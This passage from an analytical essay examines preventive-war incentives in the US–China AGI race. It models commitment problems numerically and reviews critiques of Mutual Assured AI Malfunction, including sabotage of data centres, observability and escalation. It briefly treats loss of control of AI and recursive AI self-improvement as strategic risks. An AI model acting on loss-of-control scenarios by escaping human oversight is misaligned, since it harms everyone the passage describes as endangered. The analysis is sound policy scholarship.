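In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders' decisions depend on what they expect AGI to do. If they believe a rival will soon be able to disarm them, they may attack even if that belief is wrong. Brundage also warns that a state in this position may feel an "imperative to strike first".

The running example shows how little belief this could take. Let q be the probability that the declining state gives to AGI making its rival's victory certain and free. Otherwise, AGI changes nothing. The leading state offers the whole of today's pie. Waiting is worth 1 if the fear is justified and 7.12 if it isn't, so with war destroying a fifth, the declining state fights when

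4.8 > q + 7.12(1 − q),

or when q is above about 38%. For a hidden programme that would raise the chance of winning to 0.8, the threshold was 69%. The more extreme the feared outcome, the less likely it has to be.

But if leaders expect war to destroy 90% of the total, no value of q is high enough. Fears about AGI are therefore most dangerous when leaders also believe that they can keep a war limited or that their own deterrent is about to stop working.

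Mueller sets out three ways to make an attack less attractive. A state can protect or hide its AI facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals something they would lose by attacking, such as a share in the technology. Threats of retaliation work badly against sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the protective approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, proposing that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to keep working through an attack. In Powell's model, this lowers what the declining state can get by fighting but doesn't reduce the shift in power it fears.

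### How large is the lead, and how fast could it turn into power?

The American lead in AI models is currently a matter of months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that the best Chinese model available for download was about three months behind the best public American ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity, which matters more for military use. Neither comparison covers models that companies have not released.

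Anthropic, an American AI company with a commercial interest in the matter, attributes the gap to China's shortage of computing power. It says Chinese labs have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls and by training their models on the outputs of American ones. If Washington stopped both, the American lead would probably grow. This would make China less able to threaten the United States with AI, but would also increase the shift in power that China has reason to fear.

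A lead of a few months would matter little if it took years to turn a model into military power. Fearon and other sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before armed forces can use them. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that the advantage may go to whichever country fields AI fastest across its forces, regardless of who has the best model. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly concludes that AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that turning its capabilities into power might sometimes prove unworkable.

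Suppose the leading state needed two years to turn AGI into new weapons and its rival was six months behind. The rival would have AGI of its own for eighteen months before the first weapons arrived. The rival might still field such weapons later than the leader, but it would not face an opponent with a monopoly on AGI.

This estimate could be wrong, because AI might widen the lead by speeding up its own development, as Patell and Guest note, and some uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, need no new factories. But a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would probably require large-scale physical systems, for example to track submarines or intercept missiles. On present evidence, the jump to certain and costless victory within a single period looks unlikely, though a series of smaller gains could still add up to a large one.

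China's intentions are also uncertain. The CNAS study finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but that the Chinese AI community is less focused on it than Silicon Valley is. A government that doubts AGI's importance has less reason to fight over it, but an American breakthrough could quickly change that government's mind.

### Strikes on Chinese data centres

Stokes also considers what the United States might do if it fell behind. He recommends running a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

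*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that, according to the study, a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and conventional weapons could destroy data centres. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* (Developpez.com) quotes Stokes's warning that this last option would be the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to war. The published recommendation is to study intervention, not to bomb China.

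At an online event in early September, Stokes said that American agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Some press accounts mix these remarks with the text of the study.

Data centres are easier targets than underground enrichment plants. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, and that such sites are costly to hide. It is much harder to observe what happens inside them. The CNAS study warns that AGI might not arrive at a single, recognisable moment, so an attacker could know where to strike without knowing whether it was too early or too late.

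How much risk an attacker should accept depends on how large a shift in power it fears. Suppose a strike would delay AGI by two years, a period is one year, and the old division of the pie holds during the delay. Suppose also that the strike might start a nuclear war that leaves the attacker with nothing. If AGI would give the rival certain and costless victory, the attacker gains by striking as long as the chance of nuclear war is below about 46%. If AGI would raise the rival's chance of winning only to 0.8, the attacker gains only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 5%. Even a state that feared a large loss of power could therefore have good reason not to strike.

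### Promising not to use a lead

The most direct remedy would be a believable promise by the leading state not to exploit its lead. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise. They use "trampling" for the outcome that rivals fear most, in which America uses AI to threaten their survival as states. They doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, but argue that rivals might attack if they believed it was.

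One approach is to send costly signals, which either reveal the sender's intentions or change its incentives. A government might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, knowing that it would lose its reputation if it broke its word. Patell and Guest see two problems with this. The penalty has to outweigh the gains from trampling on that sovereignty, which AGI would make much larger, and an aggressive government could behave well until it was strong enough to stop. Intentions can also change, because a new president might not share the old one's restraint, or the same president might lose it once dominance was within reach.

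In the running example, if AGI would let the leading state take all 10, the rival needs to be sure of getting about 4.2 from the next period on, or it will do better by fighting now. The penalty for breaking the promise would therefore have to be at least 42% of everything the leading state stood to gain. Public embarrassment is unlikely to be that large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments can punish a state only if they will still have some power over it.

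This last difficulty also weakens a game-theoretic argument for expecting cooperation. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a single round in which the United States and China would gain most jointly by cooperating, but each does better individually by sabotaging the other. In repeated games of this kind, states that care about the future can often sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate later. In Powell's model, caring about the future makes war more likely. If AGI ended a rival's ability to retaliate, the hope of future cooperation would do little to restrain the leading state.

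Patell and Guest's other approach, which they call a foreclosure guarantee, is to make trampling difficult or impossible. With war destroying a fifth, such a guarantee would have to keep the leading state's later chance of winning below about 72%. Some of the measures they discuss could start soon, such as changing who can authorise war or writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide AI models' behaviour. Others, including escrow arrangements and systems that degrade automatically, depend partly on technology that does not yet exist. Patell and Guest think that if the United States were certain to gain powerful new capabilities alone, credible restraint would be difficult and might take technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy work.

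Real rivals would be easier to reassure because they would be less certain. They might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one against them. Suppose China saw an 80% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, an 80% chance that the United States is about to get it. The combined chance would be 64%. To stay below the 38% threshold, the United States would only have to convince China that the chance of its exploiting the advantage was less than about 59%. A promise too weak to reassure a rival that was certain of the first two points could therefore still prevent a war. The promise might not need to last forever either, if China expected to catch up. Michael Mazarr of RAND and researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies have discussed related forms of restraint in shorter work.

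A promise of good intentions would not reassure a rival that feared the leading state would lose control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control a third danger of the race, alongside defeat and war. The rival would want evidence that the system was safe, or a halt to its development.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might eventually help with the commitment problem by monitoring arms control agreements and enabling states to make binding commitments. But the leading state would have to accept those commitments, and its rival would have to trust them, before the lead became decisive. If the first AI able to enforce such a bargain was also the one that gave its owner a decisive advantage, the leading state's offer to bind itself would come too late.

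## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and its critics

If a state cannot credibly promise how it would use a decisive lead, its rivals may try to stop it from gaining one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the prospect of sabotage by rivals can deter states from bidding for AI dominance at all. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

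### Why rivals would not wait

A state that races to superintelligence might control it and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would see a threat to their survival in both cases and would disable the project while they still could. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, add that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

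This is a commitment problem, although the original paper has no formal model of one. It cites Fearon's 1995 article in connection with preventive action but does not cite Powell.

The danger is greatest in what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement, because a lead of a few months could then become overwhelming. A rival could respond with espionage, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think threats against AI projects are practical because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, most companies have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

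Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose measures to keep these threats from leading to war. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and leave the centres exposed enough to be sabotaged. Inspections, eventually with help from AI, would distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services.

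### Does MAIM already exist?

The paper's abstract claims that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI powers, but the paper's questions and answers refer to a dynamic that "may soon exist". In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same three authors expect that MAIM "will become the default regime".

The argument that mutual assured AI malfunction already exists is that states have both the means and a motive to interfere with each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands prepare such operations even when less is at stake. But the capacity for sabotage deters a state only if that state expects it to be used. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an early 2026 essay for RAND, Mazarr found little sign of that expectation. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and most reports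 suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition with no approaching moment of strategic defeat.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the prediction. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how much less likely the prediction becomes when it depends on several steps.

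### What deterrence would require

MAIM turns the motive for preventive war into a threat. If the threat works, the leading state never starts the project, so power does not shift. Debs and Monteiro found the same peaceful outcome when a rival would probably detect a weapons programme and would rather fight than accept it.

The running example gives an idea of how reliable the threat must be. Without AGI, the leading state can expect 3.2. Suppose that a project costs 0.5, as the hidden weapons programme did, and would bring certain and costless victory from the next period on. Success is then worth 0.32 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.32 before costs. If the rival stops the project, the leading state is back to 3.2 and has wasted 0.5. With s as the chance that the rival detects and stops the project, going ahead is worthwhile when

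(1 − s)(9.32 − 3.2) > 0.5,

which means when s is below about 92%. The table shows how this threshold changes with what the leading state expects.

| What the leading state expects | Chance of being stopped that would deter it |
|---|---|
| Success would raise its chance of winning to 0.8 | 83% |
| Success would bring certain and costless victory | 92% |
| The same, but with even odds of losing control of the AI and ending up with nothing | 69% |
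| Certain and costless victory, but the loss of everything it now has if the rival stops it | 60% |

States are harder to deter when the prize is bigger, so MAIM has to be most reliable in the case that most worries Hendrycks and his co-authors. Fear of losing control makes deterrence easier because it makes the prize less attractive to the state pursuing it. The assumed cost of 0.5 may make deterrence look easier than it is. Companies would build many of the same data centres for commercial reasons, so the extra cost of a bid for dominance could be small.

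The leading state must also believe that it will be safe if it holds back. In the last row of the table, if the state sees a 30% chance of losing everything even when it obeys the rules, the chance of being stopped must rise from 60% to about 71% to deter it.

A state with a law-abiding AI industry has reason to worry that a rival will sabotage it anyway, because the rival may lose little by doing so. Suppose that sabotage would permanently prevent the shift in power, and that a very patient saboteur would lose only 2% of the total, including the risk of retaliation. A shift of 2.5 percentage points would be enough to justify sabotage, whereas a war that destroys a fifth of the total would require a shift of 25 points. Ordinary progress in AI might produce the smaller shift. The saboteur's small loss makes the threat of sabotage believable, but it also makes it harder to believe that a rival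 would leave a law-abiding AI industry alone. This is a second commitment problem, and MAIM works only if states can solve it.

A state that holds back must also trust its rival not to race ahead. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably accept limits on its own projects. Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, but he concedes that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

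### Can rivals see what is happening?

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, sets out four difficulties in monitoring a rival's AI progress. Governments can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, as it did when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025. A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to notice. Work is spread across many laboratories. The espionage needed to watch a rival also helps a state steal the rival's technology, so the rival may treat the spying as a hostile act.

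The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, or it might fail to detect a new type of model.

False alarms become more likely when a rival loses little by carrying out sabotage. Suppose that sabotage would certainly work and would lose the rival 0.2 of one pie, and that the rival otherwise keeps 0.68 of each pie. If the feared project would bring certain victory without losses, the rival gains from sabotage when it thinks the chance that the project exists is above about 3%. For a war that destroyed a fifth of the total, the threshold was 38%, even after the leading state had offered the whole current pie.

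Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would improve visibility. Poor visibility does make a race dangerous, but it is a particular problem for deterrence, because a state that expects to escape notice has little reason to hold back.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute finds a circularity in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's suggestion that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. To make that threat, a state has to know when its rival has crossed the line, which it may not know without inspections. It could threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to AI, but that would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments will not accept inspections without a strong reason, and that mutual vulnerability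 could provide one.

Evidence from late 2026 mostly supports the critics. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He added that public estimates of the computation used to train the company's Claude models had typically been too high, so a rival that judged Anthropic's progress from them would have been using the wrong figures. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so data centres remain worth watching, but they are better evidence of a country's capacity than of its current activity.

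A company's released models also don't fully reveal its capabilities. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

A foreign intelligence agency might steal a company's internal evidence about its AI progress and still not know what it meant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The outside evaluators could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

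Companies have begun to disclose more. OpenAI and Anthropic have published how their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, has fallen over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use such measurements to set common limits, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. These measurements might also help governments agree on a line, but Kaplan notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Anthropic also promised, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to give evaluators from several outside organisations the kind of access that its internal risk teams have. MAIM would require Chinese companies to be as open, and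 each government to trust the other side's evaluators.

The two governments have taken a smaller step. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese announcement simply refers to AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, which also reports plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

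An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not show either government what the other's laboratories were building. That would take verification, and Delaney thinks the stability of any MAIM regime depends on it. Hendrycks and Khoja mention methods of confirming where chips are and using AI to inspect data centres, and call the early work promising. AI Frontiers objects that the tools might arrive only after AI had passed the critical thresholds.

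### Where is the line?

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China would decide that American progress had gone too far. The United States could keep advancing without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without human involvement, as one line that they think would clearly warrant sabotage if crossed. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Talks could narrow the uncertainty, and the early stages of sabotage would warn a state that it was going too far.

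Vague threats can deter, but recursion is a difficult place to draw the line. Abecassis argues that a limit there leaves almost no margin for error, because a state could turn permitted AI research into a decisive advantage very quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to take months or years and say that better inspections could support an earlier limit.

Recursion may also have no clear starting point. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, according to AP (2026), and the company says AI increasingly helps build its successors. A rival could watch automation rise for years without finding an obvious point to intervene. Abecassis would rather limit chip production or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Such limits would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

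In Powell's terms, small steps weaken MAIM but don't necessarily threaten peace. As in Fearon's 1996 model, China might never find the next small loss worth fighting over, so it might not stop an American bid for dominance or go to war over it. War becomes a danger again if Chinese leaders look far enough ahead to see that the steps lead to American dominance.

### Would sabotage work?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would hold back a determined state for long, because the state could rebuild its data centres, move its work elsewhere or spread it across many sites. Abecassis adds that developers keep saved copies of their models and can return to them. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace. He acknowledges that this is a small sample.

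A delay has to be very long to deter anyone in the running example. Suppose that the rival is certain to delay a project once by T periods but cannot stop it. The leading state still gains by starting as long as

0.9ᵀ × 6.12 > 0.5,

which holds for any delay of less than about 24 periods. Sabotage would have to be repeated, or become much more damaging, before the leading state gave up.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project. A state that expects sabotage must divert money from research to protection, and it may choose less risky methods. If it refuses to negotiate after several warnings, its rivals learn something about its intentions. A defender of MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that stealing a model also works as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

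These are good reasons for a rival to use sabotage, but weaker reasons for the leading state not to race. The states would still be racing, though more slowly. The rival might need only a few extra months to catch up, or might find its own projects under attack too.

Sabotage may also get harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI projects will become very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert methods. MAIM would then depend on threats of missile strikes, which would make it dangerously unstable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability likewise requires that each side be able to see what the other is doing and sabotage it.

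### Escalation and the nuclear parallel

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state loses little by ignoring the threat. If it stops its project, it gives up the same thing that an attack would take away. In the running example, stopping saves it only the 0.5 that the project costs. To deter a state that hopes to win everything, a rival would probably have to threaten much more than that state's AI programme, as in the last row of the table. That makes the threat stronger but also more likely to lead to war.

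In a later essay, Mazarr gives further reasons to doubt the threat. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted might block the attack. In the meantime, each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, producing what the RAND researchers called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

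The target can also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat to show that vague limits can work. If this threat has kept rivals from attacking the American power grid, it might also keep China from attacking American data centres.

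Hendrycks and Khoja think many of these comparisons with MAD are irrelevant. MAIM depends on disrupting a project before it succeeds rather than on retaliating after an attack, as MAD does, so the saboteur needs neither a secure second strike nor proof of who attacked whom. They also regard a bid for total dominance as the real act of aggression and sabotage as self-defence. Few governments see AI development that way today, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, as attitudes to nuclear deterrence did.

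MAIM's proponents compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. This comparison fits MAIM better than mutual assured destruction (MAD) does, but it is less reassuring, because inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the strikes on its nuclear sites. If attacks on data centres had a similar effect, states would lose the ability to monitor rivals' AI projects, which MAIM depends on.

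Hendrycks and Khoja argue that having no agreed structure would be worse, because frightened states might attack earlier and with less warning. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. A deal between the United States and China would not remove that danger, since both might keep to it and still alarm Russia.

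Mazarr would instead disperse and protect AI industries to make them harder to attack, and combine this with mutual restraint. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's decision to fortify its projects and refuse inspections as evidence of hostile intentions. Mazarr's approach is safer if AI advances gradually, as he expects, because no single step would give a rival much reason to attack. If AI leaps ahead suddenly, however, the same fortifications could convince the rival that it had to act before they were finished.
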